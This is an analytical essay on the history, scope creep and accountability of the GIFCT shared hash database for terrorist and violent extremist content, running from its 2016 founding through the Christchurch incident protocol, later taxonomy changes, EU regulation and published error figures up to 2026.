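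The record is a little more complicated than Citron's account, in which Silicon Valley rejected the idea of a database and then reversed itself within six months. Reuters' *Google, Facebook Quietly Move Toward Automatic Blocking of Extremist Videos* (2016) describes a conference call in late April, led by Facebook, at which companies discussed CEP's system and two alternatives, a new non-profit under industry control or the expansion of an existing one. All the options used hashing. YouTube and Facebook were already matching Islamic State videos on their own sites, with technology first developed for copyright. The companies most disliked letting an outside group define unacceptable content. According to the Counter Extremism Project's *CEP’s Dr. Hany Farid*, they never adopted eGLYPH in the years that followed, though CEP offered it free.

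Keeping control of the database addressed the companies' worry about outsiders. It did much less about demands that governments might make, since governments could make the same demands of Facebook.

### The December 2016 announcement

A month before the Forum's ministerial meeting on 8 December, and before the public had heard of the database, the Council listed the launch of a "Joint Referrals Platform with industry" among the expected results. It also asked governments whether they saw a pressing need for legislation. EDRi quotes the Commission as saying that industry was developing this platform "with full Europol involvement". The platform was very probably the database or an early version of it, though the name suggests something closer to Europol's reporting system than to what the companies eventually described.

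Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced their shared database on 5 December, the day before the Commission published its critical assessment of the hate-speech code. Citron thinks the companies chose the date to lessen the assessment's impact. Abdollah, reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that the companies also hoped to head off legislation in the United States.

The full text, in Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, sets out who could do what:

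- A company could add hashes of "violent terrorist imagery or terrorist recruitment videos or images" that it had removed from its own service. The companies would begin with the most extreme material, which was "most likely to violate" all four companies' policies.
- Each company would decide for itself which hashes to contribute.
- When another company found a match, it would review the material under its own definition of terrorist content. Matches would "not be automatically removed".
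- Each company would keep its own appeals process and its own way of handling government requests. The database would hold no personally identifiable information.

Facebook hosted the database, according to RFE/RL's *Social-Media Giants Team Up To Curb Terrorist Content* (2016).

The rule on what could go in was looser than it sounded. A company had to guess what three other companies would ban, but nobody else had to agree before it added a hash to the database. Recruitment material did not have to show violence. The companies said they would start with the "most extreme" material but did not commit to stopping there.

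Microsoft's plans show how broad contributions to the database could be. In May 2016, it defined terrorist content as material posted by or in support of groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list that showed graphic violence, encouraged violence or recruitment, or endorsed such a group or its acts (quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft pledges to remove terrorist content from its online services*). In 2017, Microsoft said it intended to hash and contribute images and videos that people reported and it identified as terrorist content. Taken literally, that includes a video that praises a listed group but shows nobody being hurt. Whether Microsoft added any such video is unknown.

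European officials described the database in stronger terms than its owners did. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Remarks by Commissioner Avramopoulos at the press conference*, told journalists on 8 December that "we have established" a tool to ensure that marked content "never reappears online". The Commission's press release that day, *EU Internet Forum*, kept the companies' wording about reviewing matches and removing them "as appropriate". A year later Avramopoulos (2017), in *Fighting terrorism online*, said that the purpose was to make removals "permanent and irreversible". The database could not guarantee that, because each company reviewed matches for itself, so either the commissioner misunderstood the design or he expected the reviews to end in removal.

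The promise about automatic removal did not hold up well either. The database began operating in spring 2017. That December, the four companies wrote in a joint update on Microsoft's blog that members used the database to remove matching material or, "in some cases, block terrorist content before it is even posted".

This may not strictly break the promise. A company could watch a listed video once, decide that it broke the company's rules, and block every later copy. It would have applied its own policy to the file, as the announcement required. But it would not have looked at who was posting the new copy, or why, so it could not have distinguished a reporter's post from a recruiter's.

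### GIFCT and the question of a separate list

On 26 June 2017 the same four companies founded GIFCT and brought the database under it. In a joint statement posted by Microsoft (2017), they promised work on detection technology, research, and help for smaller firms. They also wrote that the scope of the work "will evolve over time", because terrorists' tactics would change. This gave fair warning of the later changes to the inclusion criteria, but the companies did not name anyone who would have to approve them.

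None of this extended a child-abuse list. In 2016 the companies committed to creating a new database, which Facebook hosted, and they did not propose adding terrorist material to the lists of NCMEC or the IWF in any of the founding documents. CEP's rejected plan would also have created a new office with a new database. NCMEC appears in the Reuters report only as a possible model. In *Combating Terrorist-Related Content Through AI and Information Sharing*, Brittan Heller (2019) likewise treats NCMEC's hash sharing as a similar but separate effort. The closest thing to an exception is the option, raised on the April call, of expanding an existing industry-controlled non-profit. Reuters did not name the organisation, and the companies did not choose that option.

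The terrorist-content database reused the technique of matching known files, but not PhotoDNA's list. A person who feared in 2009 that the list would one day contain political videos was therefore wrong, though somewhat right that the method would spread. PhotoDNA's success mattered mainly because companies could no longer credibly tell governments that matching known images across the internet was impossible. Farid complained to PRI that they had tried this excuse for both child-abuse images and terrorist content. Copyright matching had also weakened the excuse, and it may have contributed more of the technology.

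The database's founding also doesn't fit Koops's definition of function creep very well, because the companies announced it publicly. But they announced it as a commitment rather than a proposal open to comment. Adoption was formally voluntary, but the companies were acting under threat of legislation, which made it much less voluntary in practice.

### The objection from definition and context

The day after the announcement, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights group, urged the companies to reconsider. In *Takedown Collaboration by Private Companies Creates Troubling Precedent*, CDT pointed out that there is no internationally agreed definition of terrorist propaganda. Companies are allowed to ban far more speech than governments are, so much of what entered the database would probably be lawful in the United States. CDT expected that, without a clear rule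 on what to submit, people inside and outside the companies would press them to add many other kinds of disturbing material.

CDT also argued that the comparison with child-abuse material fails because a terrorist video can be lawful in some contexts, such as a news report or research.

Farid's advice to stick to the worst material deals with much of the problem of definition, since hardly anyone disputes that a beheading filmed by Islamic State is terrorist content. The advice doesn't help with the problem of context, because the most horrific clips are often the most newsworthy and the most useful as evidence. A narrower list would still catch lawful uses of the files on it, and only a person looking at each post could tell those uses from unlawful ones.

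CDT's third worry was that governments could use the database indirectly, which the announcement had not ruled out. Suppose Europol reports a video to one platform, which removes it under its own terms and then shares the hash. Europol's request has now reached every member, although no government has added anything to the database. Avramopoulos seems to have regarded this as the database's purpose, since he introduced it as the solution to material reappearing after Europol had got it taken down.

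### "Censorship creep"

Citron developed a related argument in *What to Do about the Emerging Threat of Censorship Creep* (2017) and a longer article in 2018. She warned of what she called *censorship creep*, in which removals that begin with violent propaganda spread to news, political criticism and other protected speech.

Her argument depends on how companies enforce their rules. A French court can order a platform to block a video in France. If French officials instead persuade the platform that the video breaks its terms of service, the platform usually removes it everywhere, and no court considers the matter. Regulators therefore gain more from a "voluntary" change than from a law, provided they can credibly threaten to legislate. European governments could, because European law has no strong presumption against restricting speech. Terms like "violent extremist material" are vague enough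 to be applied more broadly, and the shared database then spreads one company's decision to the others.

Citron compares this with the platforms' bans on sexual images posted without consent. Campaigners had been asking for those bans since 2011, but the large platforms adopted them only after a public scandal in 2014. On extremism, they changed course within months of a threat from regulators. This comparison and the contrast with Lieberman's failure in 2008 suggest that European threats mattered. But Islamic State had changed public opinion since 2008, and American officials were also pressing for the change, so the European threats don't fully explain it.

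Citron argues that the creep had begun, citing Jourová's criticism of the companies in December 2016 for failing to remove "online radicalization, terrorist propaganda, and fake news". False news stories were not illegal under EU law, and the code was not about them. Her criticism is good evidence that officials' demands had widened, but not that the database had, and nobody outside the companies, including Citron, could inspect the database to check.

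The size of the database is weak evidence that the companies were sharing only part of what they took down, as they claimed. It held about 40,000 hashes in December 2017, while YouTube alone removed 150,000 videos for violent extremism in the second half of that year. Many of those videos were probably copies of one another, which would explain some of the gap. By the end of 2018, the database held more than 100,000 hashes.

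Citron and CDT proposed overlapping safeguards. Heller, then at Harvard, interviewed people connected with GIFCT and described how far the companies had gone toward adopting these safeguards by early 2019.

| Issue | CDT's proposal | Citron's proposal | What Heller found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes from governments | Refuse them all | Refuse them all, or require several reviews and approval by senior staff | Governments had no direct access |
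| Definition | Publish a strict rule for entries | Publish definitions with examples | No fixed definition; members applied their own terms |
| Outside scrutiny | Periodic checks by an independent party | Public reports on every government request | No external audit |
| Appeals | Appeals for each post, and a delay before sharing its hash | Notice to the user and a chance to appeal | No right of appeal within the database |

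Citron also wanted companies to consult ombudsmen with a background in journalism, who could recognise newsworthy material before it was removed. Under her rules for government requests, officials and any group acting for them would have to identify themselves and use a separate channel, and moderators would start from a presumption against removal. These rules would partly close the indirect route through Europol, because a platform would know which removals had begun with a government. But the rules depend on companies resisting the same officials whose threats, on Citron's account, they had just given in to.

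### Whose rules, in a small firm

The companies mainly replied that a hash only flagged content for review. Each member would check matches against its own rules, they said, so the database could not impose a common standard. This was plausible for Facebook, because a spokeswoman told Abdollah that staff reviewed image matches to avoid removing legitimate uses, such as a photograph published by a news organisation.

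It is less plausible for a small service. By December 2017 the members included the question-and-answer site Ask.fm and the text-sharing site Justpaste.it, as well as larger firms such as Snap and LinkedIn. Islamic State supporters liked to post links to Justpaste.it, and Heller sees their use of such sites as deliberate exploitation of firms with little money or expertise. Brookings, a Washington think tank, has argued that the vast majority of technology companies can't build counterterrorism expertise in-house.

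A site with two moderators might get 400 matches a day. If it takes five minutes to open each post, identify the language and decide whether the user is praising the video or reporting on it, checking every match would take 33 hours a day, and the moderators have 16 between them. The site could check a sample, or it could trust Facebook and block everything. Blocking everything carries almost no risk for the site. A wrongly deleted post produces one annoyed user, who may not know why it vanished, while a beheading video left online after a larger company has flagged it could lead to a headline or a lawsuit. CDT predicted that small firms would block whatever was in the database, and thought a shared hash might even create a legal expectation that every member was on notice.

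Nobody published the figures that would settle this, such as how often members reviewed a match and left the post up. Campaigners later complained in an open letter to the European Parliament, hosted by Article 19, that lawmakers had no meaningful information about how well the database worked or how it affected people's rights. But members have strong incentives to block matches, and these grow stronger as membership spreads from companies with thousands of reviewers to companies with a handful. A mistake by one large contributor could then remove a lawful clip from a dozen sites. The clip's owner would have to appeal to each site separately, and CDT found nothing in the companies' plans to show that a contributor who admitted the error could tell the others.

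## 2019 to 2022: from a United Nations list to livestreams and manifestos

GIFCT's first *Transparency Report* (July 2019) set out the database's inclusion criteria more than two years after the database began operating. According to the report, the founding companies had decided in 2017 to accept "content relating to organizations on the UN Terrorist Sanctions lists". In practice this meant al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and their affiliates. Only months before the report, Heller had found no fixed definition, so the companies had either kept the rule private or applied it loosely.

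The rule was also vaguer than it looked. Some later GIFCT documents describe the permitted material as "produced by" listed groups, which is narrower than "relating to" them. A supporter's tribute to Islamic State, for example, would fit only the broader wording.

Companies labelled each hash as a credible threat, graphic violence against defenceless people, recruitment and instruction, or glorification of terrorist acts. Glorification covered anything that "glorifies, praises, condones or celebrates attacks after the fact". It made up 85.5% of the database in July 2019, and graphic violence made up 4.8%. In 2016 the companies had promised to begin with the most extreme material. A triumphant video of an execution could reasonably carry either label, so these figures don't prove that the companies had moved on to milder material, but it is harder to judge whether a video condones an attack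 than whether it shows one.

### Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. According to the company's *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), the live video had fewer than 200 views, and nobody reported it during the 17 minutes it lasted. The first report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook took it down, but by then a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy.

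In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It stopped 1.2 million at upload, so roughly one in five got past its matching software. YouTube at times received one copy per second, according to Just Security's *Scramble to Erase New Zealand Attack Videos Exposes Pitfalls Too*.

*A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) explained why so many copies of the video got through. Some people edited it deliberately to defeat detection. Others filmed a television with their phones, recorded their screens or re-cut the footage for websites. A shaky recording of a screen can look too different for a perceptual hash to match. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack as well.

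Facebook also banned the video when people shared it to raise awareness, and even when a news report used only a segment. Rosen acknowledged that some people had posted it to condemn the killings. For this one video, Facebook had adopted its rule for child-abuse images, which are banned regardless of context.

It shared the 800 versions with other companies through the GIFCT database. The killer belonged to no group on the UN list, so GIFCT created a new label, "New Zealand Perpetrator Content", and what it called a crisis bank. GIFCT said it did this because the video and the killer's manifesto were spreading across many services, and because the New Zealand authorities had "deemed all manifesto and attack video content illegal". A national government's ruling therefore helped decide what companies would search for around the world. Few people would object to that ruling, but the same reasoning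 would be much more troubling if it were applied to a government's ban on videos of protests.

This was list expansion, and the companies published the criteria for it four months after making the change. They could hardly have held a consultation while copies were arriving every second, but they could have treated the Christchurch material as a single exception. Instead, they turned it into a standing procedure.

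### How the incident protocol opens the database

GIFCT wrote the Content Incident Protocol in April 2019 and announced it in July. GIFCT (2019) described the trigger as a real-world event involving "murder or attempted murder" of defenceless civilians. The fuller version in GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* has four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There has been a "terrorist, violent extremist, or mass violence event".
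2. The attacker or an accomplice streamed or recorded it on video.
3. The video shows murder or attempted murder.
4. It is spreading on members' services, or so widely elsewhere that this seems inevitable.

GIFCT's Operating Board then decides whether to activate the protocol. If it does, members can add hashes of the attacker's video and related material, and GIFCT alerts the governments concerned. The protocol ends when members see uploads fall, but the hashes stay in the database and members can keep adding more.

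The founding companies have dominated the board. When GIFCT became an independent non-profit in 2020, the board consisted of Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, plus at least one other member company in rotation. GIFCT (2020) also describes an advisory committee that included seven governments and 12 civil-society organisations. The committee's chair attended board meetings but had no vote.

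The first condition includes the words "mass violence", so an attack can meet it without a political motive. In July 2019 the companies tested their procedures on images of a murder in Utica, New York, that had nothing to do with terrorism. They later deleted the test hashes, according to a footnote in GIFCT's *Transparency Report* (2021). Later activations included attacks in Perry, Iowa, and Eskişehir, Turkey. GIFCT calls these events "mass violent" and others "violent extremist". So a database created for terrorist propaganda came to accept footage of killings that GIFCT itself doesn't describe as terrorism.

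There is a good practical reason not to require a motive before adding hashes. Copies spread fastest in the first hour, when the killer's motive may still be unknown, so waiting for it would mean adding the hashes too late. This justifies adding them quickly, but it doesn't explain why they should stay once the motive is known.

The board first used the finished protocol after a shooting in Halle, Germany, in October 2019, and again after one in Glendale, Arizona, in May 2020. In 2021 GIFCT added a lower level, the Content Incident, for attackers who had produced photographs, audio or text but no video. After a gunman's attack in Buffalo, New York, on 14 May 2022, the protocol stayed active for just under 26 hours. GIFCT (2022) reported that members added about 740 distinct images and 130 videos, and could also add the killer's manifesto. Most of these items were images, and a newspaper might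 print a still from an attack.

The board has since opened the database more often. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* lists nine full activations and two Content Incidents between October 2019 and September 2025, when GIFCT replaced both levels with a single "Perpetrator Content Incident". It declared eight of those between December 2025 and September 2026. GIFCT writes that the framework "grew in scope to encompass more and increasingly varied events". More killers may also be filming themselves, so the faster pace doesn't show that the board has lowered its standards.

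### The case for widening

In September 2019 GIFCT added "violent extremists" to its mission statement, in line with the Christchurch Call, commitments that governments and companies made after the attack. But the ordinary criteria for the database still depended on the UN list. In February 2021 GIFCT's director, Nicholas Rasmussen, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, announced a review. In a letter (GIFCT, 2021), he called the lack of a framework for other ideologies a "critical gap".

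By July 2021 the database covered about 320,000 distinct images and videos. About 93% of the hashes related to groups on the UN list, and the rest came from the attacks in Christchurch, Halle and Glendale. Companies could share hashes of Islamic State recruitment videos at any time, but they could share hashes of far-right material only when an attacker had recently filmed himself trying to kill people.

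The report that came out of the review, *Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy*, opens with manifestos. Anders Breivik published 1,518 pages before killing 77 people in Norway in 2011. The Christchurch killer cited Breivik, and the man who killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, later in 2019 cited the Christchurch killer. In the report, GIFCT (2021) argued that letting such documents circulate freely raises the risk of further attacks. None of the three qualified for the database, because their authors were not on the UN list and the database did not accept PDFs. (This sits awkwardly with the 2019 explanation of the crisis bank, which mentioned the Christchurch manifesto. Perhaps members could list pictures of its pages but not the document.)

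Critics also considered the database's narrow scope unfair. A human rights assessment that GIFCT commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility found that many of the people consulted saw that scope as part of a wider bias in counterterrorism. Just Security pointed out that when companies concentrate on al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State, their mistakes fall mostly on Muslim and Middle Eastern communities. It quoted a Twitter employee who said that aggressive enforcement against Islamic State could also flag innocent accounts, such as Arabic-language broadcasters.

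I think the fairness argument is strong as a complaint and weaker as a reason to expand.

Adding neo-Nazi manifestos spreads scrutiny more evenly, but it doesn't help the Arabic broadcaster whose video a company wrongly removed. Only greater accuracy or a working appeal would do that.

### What the experts proposed and what GIFCT took

GIFCT chose five proposals from more than a dozen submissions. They differed mainly in what a company would have to judge.

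| Proposal from | What companies would judge | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| University of Queensland and the Australian Muslim Advocacy Network | How extreme a group is, on a scale from partisan through fringe and violent extremist to terrorist | What counts as normal varies by region and changes over time |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) | Whether material is inspirational, ideological or instructional, even with no group behind it | Much inspirational material is non-violent, such as memes, music and novels |
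| Members of GIFCT's advisory committee | What the material does, such as recruiting or calling for action, and on what kind of platform | The scheme reached well beyond hash matching |
| START, a research centre at the University of Maryland | Information from its database of terrorist attacks | The data ran a year behind |
| Hedayah, a centre in Abu Dhabi | A definition built from elements that governments' definitions share | Those definitions vary widely |

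ISD's scheme, which Davey, Comerford and colleagues (2022) also published separately in *A Taxonomy for the Classification of Post-Organisational Violent Extremist & Terrorist Content*, addressed the hardest problem. Many recent attackers had belonged to no organisation, so even a perfect list of groups would have missed them.

Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole, two academics who reviewed the proposals for GIFCT, suggested four tiers of content. The first covered depictions of terrorist violence and plans for attacks, the second calls for violence and praise of it, the third extremist ideology that doesn't call for violence, and the fourth hateful or dehumanising ideas. Their example for the fourth was a tweet by Michael Flynn, a former Trump administration official, claiming that "fear of Muslims is rational". They would have admitted material from the third and fourth tiers only if it had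 a clear link to a designated group or person.

That made the list of designated people very important, and they recommended that GIFCT develop a broader one, perhaps with partners, drawing on lists from selected democracies, companies, academics and civil-society groups. They acknowledged that this carried legal, reputational and security risks, and proposed appeals, regular independent audits and entries that expire unless reviewed. Expiry dates would have suited the incident protocol particularly well.

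GIFCT didn't expressly reject any of these ideas, but it adopted none of them in full. It announced three additions: attackers' manifestos, branded terrorist publications, and web addresses flagged by Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed initiative that helps companies deal with terrorist material. It left open whether to maintain its own list of extremist groups, which it said it lacked the staff to do.

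Two GIFCT directors, Erin Saltman and Tom Thorley, explain this caution in a chapter of the report that draws on interviews with every member company. Companies worried that undemocratic governments would press them to use lists that included journalists and opposition parties. Judging content by what it says or shows was also a problem, because instructions for making explosives appear in forums about hunting, military training and fireworks, and self-defence forums explain how to injure people. Even if some companies banned such material under other rules, Saltman and Thorley saw a "potential for scope creep" in sharing it. They wanted new categories to be specific to terrorism and violent extremism, to reflect how such material spreads, and to allow for expert scrutiny.

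GIFCT did show restraint, because it had a detailed plan in front of it that could have brought in non-violent ideology, and it chose three kinds of material that were easier to define. It also published its reasoning before making the change, which is more than it had done in 2019. But the chapter described the additions as a "crucial (though limited) first step", so they did not establish a permanent boundary.

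### The criteria in December 2022

GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) gives three ways into the database. Material can come from an entity on the UN list, or from the perpetrator of an attack that has activated the incident framework. Otherwise it must meet all four of what GIFCT calls behavioural parameters:

- Its producer is "a non-governmental entity".
- It carries "a violent extremist identifier", such as a logo, slogan or code.
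- The group or movement has "a core hate-based ideology" directed at people for characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability.
- The content itself advocates violence in support of that ideology.

These criteria are fairly demanding. Flynn's tweet would not meet them, because it doesn't call for violence. A manifesto urging people to bomb power stations to halt industrial civilisation would probably fail too, since industry isn't a protected characteristic. GIFCT worked with experts, whom the document does not name, to choose the manifestos and publications.

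GIFCT's accounts of the change don't entirely agree. The criteria include branded publications, but its public page on the database lists only manifestos and web addresses as the recent additions. GIFCT's 2022 transparency report described the addresses as hosting attackers' own footage (GIFCT, 2022), whereas the criteria refer to addresses flagged by Tech Against Terrorism, which covers Islamic State, al-Qaeda and far-right groups banned by Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Addresses were also not a new idea in 2021, since GIFCT had announced in July 2019 that it was extending the database to them.

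A hashed web address, unlike a hashed picture, can come to refer to different content, because the page's owner can replace everything on it. Somebody has to recheck the address, or the list will go on flagging the page long after the terrorist material has gone.

### Content cartels

The legal scholar evelyn douek had already questioned where this was heading. Douek (2020), in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, used that phrase for arrangements in which platforms jointly remove material or people without adequate oversight. Citron had worried about censorship spreading to new subjects, and Douek added that cooperation between companies was spreading too. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

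1. Joint action against child-abuse images works because almost everyone agrees on what they are and that they are harmful in every context.
2. That success becomes a model. People identify another threat, critics raise concerns about rights, and the seriousness of the threat wins the argument on condition that the scope stays narrow.
3. Each new category tends to be more political and harder to define than child-abuse images.
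4. Joint decisions are harder to trace and challenge than one company's decisions, and a single mistake can spread to every participant.
5. Large companies effectively set the rules for small ones, which can't afford to check each match.
6. Uniform results look like independent agreement, which gives contested decisions a legitimacy they haven't earned.

She concludes that an unaccountable group of companies can be as dangerous to public debate as an unaccountable monopoly.

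Douek doesn't want platforms to stop cooperating. Removals by companies acting alone had only moved Islamic State accounts from Telegram to a service called Riot, and then to TamTam, which was smaller and less able to respond. Small firms also can't build their own tools. YouTube spent more than $100 million on its copyright-matching technology, while one man in Poland ran JustPaste.it. He struggled to moderate posts in Arabic and might have had to remove Arabic content altogether. Joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic option, so in his case a shared database probably protected speech. Douek also thinks that an established process could help a small company resist private pressure from a government.

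Douek's evidence that the model spreads is uneven. GIFCT's move beyond the UN list supports her claim well, and Facebook's Monika Bickert told a Senate committee in 2019 that members were sharing "a broader variety of violent incidents". But for faked videos and hate speech, Douek mostly cites people calling for shared databases, which is much weaker evidence than an actual database. Companies can also act together without a shared database. After Apple removed the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones from iTunes in 2018, other platforms quickly followed without a shared list of hashes.

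Her proposed boundary is more awkward for GIFCT than her general warning. She accepts cooperation on footage of extreme violence like the Christchurch video, as long as it doesn't spread to milder material. She thinks each platform should decide openly for itself how to handle "glorification of terrorism", a label that covered 77.2% of the hashes in the database in July 2021. Many of the hashed items may also show serious violence, but GIFCT would have to re-examine most of its database to follow her rule strictly.

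She also wanted a successful appeal on one platform to correct the shared record, a gap that CDT had pointed out in 2016.

### Lost records of war crimes

Removals have also deprived investigators of evidence. Douek describes a continuing dispute between YouTube and the Syrian Archive, which preserves records of human rights abuses in Syria. YouTube had deleted more than 100,000 of the archive's videos.

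Human Rights Watch found a similar problem in its own work. For its 2020 report *Video Unavailable*, it rechecked social media posts that its publications had cited as evidence since 2007. It found that 619 of the 5,396 items, about 11%, were gone. That figure covers only posts that investigators had found and considered important enough to cite, and nobody can count those that disappeared before an investigator saw them.

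Neither figure measures the damage done by the shared database, because platforms also remove a great deal using their own software and reviewers, and some users delete their own posts. Companies don't always destroy what they remove, and may keep a copy for a time. But an investigator has to know that a video exists before asking for it, and a file blocked at upload never appears in public. Sharing the hash makes this worse, since a witness who tries another service may be blocked there too.

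GIFCT can't restore a lost video, and its database has no equivalent of the reports to NCMEC, which reach someone who can investigate. Byman and Meserole suggested an archive with controlled access for human rights organisations and academics. In December 2022, GIFCT listed discussions about legal exceptions for evidence as "ongoing".

### What the EU regulation requires

The European Union's Regulation 2021/784, on terrorist content online, has applied since 7 June 2022. It lets an authority in any member state order a hosting service to remove terrorist content, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour. An authority that has never sent the company an order must normally explain the procedure at least 12 hours beforehand. Companies that persistently fail to obey can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover.

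The regulation defines terrorist content through offences in EU law, such as inciting an attack or giving instructions for making explosives. It exempts material shared for journalism, research, education or art. A match in the GIFCT database therefore doesn't settle whether a post is illegal.

A company that must comply within an hour has little time to catch a bad order. In April 2019, before the regulation existed, a French police unit asked the Internet Archive to remove material at more than 500 web addresses as terrorist propaganda. According to Douek, the list included a page of public-domain books from Project Gutenberg and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings. The Archive could ignore that request, but a formal order carries the threat of a fine, and a company that disagrees has to comply first and challenge it afterwards.

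The regulation doesn't require hash matching. The European Commission's 2018 proposal would have let authorities impose proactive measures, including automated tools, but the final text bars them from requiring a company to use such tools or to monitor everything its users post. A removal order covers particular items, which an employee can find and delete by hand.

An authority can declare a service "exposed to terrorist content", for instance after it has received two or more final removal orders within 12 months. The service must then take specific measures against such material and report on them, and the authority can demand more if it finds them inadequate. The company chooses the measures, which can include moderators, better reporting tools or other methods. But if it deletes one copy of a video and users keep uploading others, it will probably receive more orders, and matching uploads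 against a hash list is the cheapest way to stop them. For a small service in that position, a hash list could become close to compulsory in practice.

Large platforms had been matching hashes for years, so the regulation changed much less for them. It also didn't lead many other companies to join GIFCT. Membership rose from 17 in July 2021 to 22 by the end of 2022, and one of the new members was Google, whose subsidiary YouTube had helped to found the organisation. The regulation requires companies to keep for six months any material removed under an order or a specific measure, for use in appeals and terrorism investigations. That gives prosecutors some chance of recovering a video, but a war-crimes inquiry can easily begin years after the upload.

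## 2021 to 2026: what outsiders could check, and the errors that came out

Only GIFCT and the member companies that have signed its information-sharing agreement can search the database. Even GIFCT's staff can't see what most entries stand for, because members submit hashes without the original pictures or videos. When GIFCT took over running the database from Meta in 2022, it had to ask members to check their own entries. Everyone else must rely on the totals GIFCT publishes each year and the few mistakes that have become public.

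### The database in figures

According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, the database held about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. These represented about 408,000 distinct items, since GIFCT counts versions that look nearly identical as one.

| | October 2022 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | about 2.1 million | about 2.4 million |
| Distinct images | 280,000 | 329,000 |
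| Distinct videos | 90,000 | 79,000 |
| Distinct text items | 200 | 200 |
| Hashes from attackers' own footage | about 20% | about 13% |
| Hashes labelled "glorification" | 65% | about 70% |
| Hashes labelled "recruitment and instruction" | 0.85% | about 6% |
| Hashes with feedback from another member | 1.6% | about 2% |

For 2025, GIFCT reported the last two kinds of label as shares of the hashes that have a behavioural label, which make up about 92% of the database. Glorification accounted for 75.6% on that basis. The table converts these figures to shares of the whole database, to match the 2022 figures. The conversion is rough because a company can put several labels on one hash.

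The number of hashes is a poor guide to scope. In June 2022 attackers in Udaipur, India, released a video of themselves killing one person, and at the end of 2025 that attack accounted for 119,764 hashes, about 5% of the database. A livestreamed shooting at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, accounted for three hashes. GIFCT's board had opened the database to both attacks in the same way. The difference probably reflects how many altered copies people uploaded and how many of those companies hashed.

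Distinct items are a better measure, and by that count the wider rule has not filled the database with documents. Attackers' manifestos and branded publications were among the most debated additions of 2021. But the database held about 200 text items in 2022, before GIFCT had started hashing publications, and it still held about 200 three years later, or one item in 2,000. Members can also hash manifestos as images, however, and 200 documents may include most of the ones that matter.

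The share of hashes from attackers' own footage fell even though GIFCT opened the database to seven more attacks. The number of these hashes fell from roughly 420,000 to 303,000, and the Udaipur label alone lost about 96,000, so members must have deleted or relabelled many of them. GIFCT lists general reasons for deleting hashes, such as a change of context or a lost original, but doesn't connect them with any particular attack.

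By contrast, the recruitment and instruction category grew from about 18,000 hashes to roughly 140,000. The published totals fit two explanations. Companies may be sharing more instructional material, which would matter because GIFCT's own directors warned in 2021 about instructions that also appear on hobby forums. Or they may have relabelled old entries, since GIFCT was rewriting its labelling guidance in 2022.

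The labels are even weaker evidence of accuracy. The company that adds a hash also chooses its label, so "glorification" is one reviewer's opinion of a video that most other members have never seen.

GIFCT doesn't report the number that would help most, which is how many entries were added under the newer behavioural criteria without a link to a listed group or a filmed attack. In 2021 it reported that about 93% of the hashes related to groups on the UN list, but it gave no such figure for 2025. Ideology labels might have provided some of this information, but by late 2022 members had labelled only 0.05% of hashes, around a thousand, and nearly 97% of those concerned Islamist extremism.

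A database could also follow its criteria perfectly and still reproduce their faults. Just Security noted that the UN's special rapporteur on counterterrorism and human rights had criticised sanctions lists as often political and lacking in due process. Checking entries against the UN list would not show whether governments should have put a group on it.

### Rick Astley

In September 2024, WIRED reported that GIFCT did not allow outside audits of the database. It also reported that the database had contained a Rick Astley music video, which had matched users' posts thousands of times.

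GIFCT had almost certainly described the same mistake in 2022, without naming the singer. One member left feedback on two hashes that another had added. The company that had added them looked again, found a music video that was "not violent, graphic, or explicit", and removed the hashes. GIFCT didn't explain how the video came to be included.

Two bad hashes among 2.1 million is an error rate of about one in a million. That rate counts every wrong entry equally, but a wrong entry for a pop song, which people post constantly, can affect thousands of people, while one for an obscure file may never match anything. Nobody has published how many of the matching posts companies took down.

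The feedback system worked in this case because somebody looked at a match and complained. A similar mistake would now reach more services. Twelve had access to the database in late 2022, and at the end of 2025 GIFCT named 23 that had connected or were connecting.

The complaint also led to a much larger clean-up. While rechecking its entries, the company found hashes whose originals it no longer had, and it deleted those too "out of an abundance of caution". WIRED reported that the total fell by 200,000 to 2.1 million.

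The number of deletions was probably higher. By October 2022, members had added about 290,000 hashes after that year's attacks in Buffalo, Udaipur and Memphis. If the 2.3 million figure is from before those attacks, as GIFCT's comparison with its 2021 report suggests, members must have deleted close to half a million hashes, or about a fifth of the database. Many of these may have been correct entries that nobody could check any longer, rather than errors, and GIFCT hasn't published how many there were of each.

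The 2025 figures also leave deletions unclear. GIFCT wrote that members added about 123,500 hashes and that the total grew by about 123,500. Both can be true only if members deleted almost no hashes.

### Members checking members

By October 2022, a second company had commented on 34,014 hashes. The feedback supported 94% of the entries and indicated that the other 6%, about 2,000 hashes, didn't meet the criteria.

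GIFCT also presented the disputed hashes as 0.097% of the whole database. That figure counts every hash without a comment as correct, so it isn't a reliable error rate. Applying the 6% to the whole database would give about 126,000 bad hashes, but that estimate is no more reliable. Companies probably comment when a match puzzles them, which would make errors more common in the sample than in the rest of the database. But a company that blocks matches automatically never sees the mistakes it might have reported. GIFCT warned against extrapolating from these figures.

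For 2025, it reported feedback on about 2% of hashes and wrote that the "vast majority" agreed with the entry. It gave no percentage for that majority this time, so outsiders can't tell whether the 6% has gone up or down.

Several members also reviewed random samples of their own hashes in 2022, drawn from entries tied to the UN list, entries from filmed attacks and entries that another member had questioned. They reported no significant quality errors. A very small number of hashes had the wrong label, and an even smaller number didn't belong in the database. GIFCT described these as finely balanced judgements about material that was still linked to terrorism or violent extremism.

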